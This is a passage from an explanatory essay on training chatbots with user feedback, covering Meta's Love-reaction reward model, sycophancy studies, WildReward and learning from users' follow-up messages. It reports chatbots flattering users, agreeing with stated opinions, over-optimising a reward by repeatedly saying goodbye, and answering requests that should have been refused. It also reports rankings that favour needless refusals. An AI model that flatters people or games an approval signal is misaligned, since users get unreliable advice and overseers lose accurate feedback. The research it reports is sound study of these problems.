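About one message in a thousand received a Love reaction, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 extra reactions per 100,000 messages. The version that achieved this gain lost 16% on helpfulness, as scored by another reward model, although the paper's introduction describes the gain as compatible with "maintaining helpfulness and safety".

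The rise in goodbyes is a clear case of over-optimization. People often send a Love reaction to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The two versions trained for Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

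The Love model nevertheless predicted reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. But it did not distinguish reactions that meant "thanks, that's all" from the rest, which a short reason from the user could have made possible. The model also scored proper refusals too low, because people rarely give refusals a Love reaction. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

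Meta measured how cheerful its chatbot became but not how often it endorsed false claims, though the two may be connected. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when users also stated a belief. The training targeted warmth directly, so this is only indirect evidence about approval.

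Sycophancy also has sources other than approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests of sycophancy to three open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest increases came after preference training, during a stage that rewarded checkable answers, when the model OLMo 3 went from agreeing with users' stated opinions 82% of the time to 94%.

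These results are evidence against the common assumption that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the open models learned from prepared preference pairs rather than from their users' clicks. Some of the example answers may also have come from chatbots already trained on human preferences.

### Whether written reasons would have prevented the flattery

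Asking users why they clicked would have helped OpenAI only if their answers had revealed the flattery. Someone who enjoys agreement may describe it as good advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one with no special instructions, and two instructed to be sycophantic. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with the model and another 198 use it for feedback on their emails.

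When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Yet people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Trust ratings give more information than a thumbs-up, but they were still higher for a less reliable assistant. Participants had little chance to notice the difference in reliability, though, because they were discussing matters of opinion or improving an email.

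The most sycophantic version did not earn higher ratings than the ordinary one. Ratings may therefore discourage bluntness without always rewarding more flattery. The study varied the chatbot's instructions, not its training, so it can't show what repeated training on such ratings would do.

People also praise harmful answers in words. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users congratulating models for answering requests the models should have refused. In the booking experiment, a deceived user could have written a detailed, sincere thank-you note.

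Written reasons would have been more useful to a human reader than to an algorithm that counted them as praise. A thumbs-up on advice about work looks the same whether the advice was careful or reckless. A comment such as "it agreed I should resign today" would at least give a reviewer a reason to open the conversation. OpenAI's testers gave a vague warning of this kind, and the company overruled it. More written feedback would have changed the outcome only if OpenAI had been willing to give it more weight than the thumbs-up ratings.

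### Grading what users write next

Users also explain what is wrong with an answer without being asked. Someone who replies "I said YES or NO only" is pointing out a fault, and has a reason to be clear because they still want a usable answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. They found that 26.5% retried a request with some feedback, 4.8% repeated a request without feedback, and 1.3% expressed praise or satisfaction. The rest were first requests or new ones. This is far more feedback than in the count Sharma and colleagues cite, probably because Jin and colleagues include any message that clarifies or refines a request.

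Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, turned users' follow-up messages in WildChat into training data for a reward model. A language model assigned each message one of five grades.

| The user's next message | Score for the previous answer |
|---|---|
| Rejects the answer | 1 |
| Corrects an error | 2 |
| Gives no clear sign | Left out |
| Engages with the answer, as with a relevant question | 3 |
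| Expresses satisfaction | 4 |

The researchers then counted an unclear message as positive if it was close in meaning to a positive one within two turns, which added about 12,000 examples. They also corrected 572 scores where users had complained about a proper refusal. This left about 186,000 scored answers.

The reward model, WildReward, learned to estimate the probability that an answer deserves a score above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its final score is 1 plus the sum of these three probabilities. If they are 90%, 60% and 10%, the answer scores 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a fixed meaning, so answers to different questions can be compared.

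WildReward's results were mixed but good for a model that used no preference pairs. Its larger version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, lower than seven of the eight conventional reward models it was compared with. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train a Llama chatbot, the chatbot's average on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, while training with a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4.

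The 572 corrected refusals made up only 0.3% of the data, but including them raised how often the smaller version of WildReward ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered the model's accuracy in ranking a helpful answer above a needless refusal from 97% to 72%. Both changes depend heavily on how a language model judged a few hundred angry users.

WildReward converts users' replies into numerical scores. "The date is wrong" and "you forgot the second half" would both count as corrections and score 2. The method is valuable because it collects feedback from people who never click a rating, but the score omits what they objected to, so the reward model isn't trained on that information.

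### Training on the messages themselves

Other researchers have tried to keep the content of the replies. Liu and colleagues took answers that users had criticised and had GPT-4o mini write two sets of replacements, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the user's complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. The table gives the results for conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which many users were testing chatbots. MT-Bench contains short questions, and WildBench contains longer and more detailed ones.

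| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and did harm in all four on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when the request already states everything. A complaint often adds a wish missing from the original request. For example, a user might ask for a chart and then want the y-axis labelled. Training a model to label it at once may suit most people, but the same training also teaches the model wishes that only one user had.

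Jin and colleagues had more success at Meta with a similar method. A Llama model rewrote its answers in response to users' follow-ups, and the researchers trained it to prefer the new versions. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% before training. Training on rewrites made without the follow-ups reached 46.3%, so the follow-ups accounted for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain. On AlpacaEval, a standard test with no information about individual users, the follow-ups added half a point.

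The method also depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality examples, including any rewrite that a conventional reward model scored below the original. Without filtering, the improvement on real users' requests fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The follow-ups were useful mainly when combined with a model trained on ordinary comparisons.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that training on users' behaviour mainly improved which products an agent recommended, while training on the objections they typed mainly improved how well it dealt with their concerns. A purchase shows that a product was suitable, but the agent needs the shopper's objection to learn that its last suggestion was too expensive.

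Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used self-distillation to train a model from the user's next message, without grading that message or rewriting the answer. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, and the model says yes but adds an explanation. Given the user's complaint, the model is less likely to produce the extra words, so training discourages them but not the "yes".

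They trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Most scores rose slightly. Qwen3-8B went from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and Qwen3-8B's score on hard maths and coding prompts fell by 0.6 points. Unrelated messages did little damage. If the user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the probabilities barely changed, and the model learned almost nothing from the exchange.

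The same method can adapt a chatbot to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, 50 exchanges were enough for the trained model's answers to beat the original's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes, the model soon adapted. Quick adaptation is useful for a preference about length, but a user who objects to every criticism could presumably teach the chatbot to stop criticising just as quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest that developers could include principles for interpreting feedback in the prompt that shows the model the user's reply.
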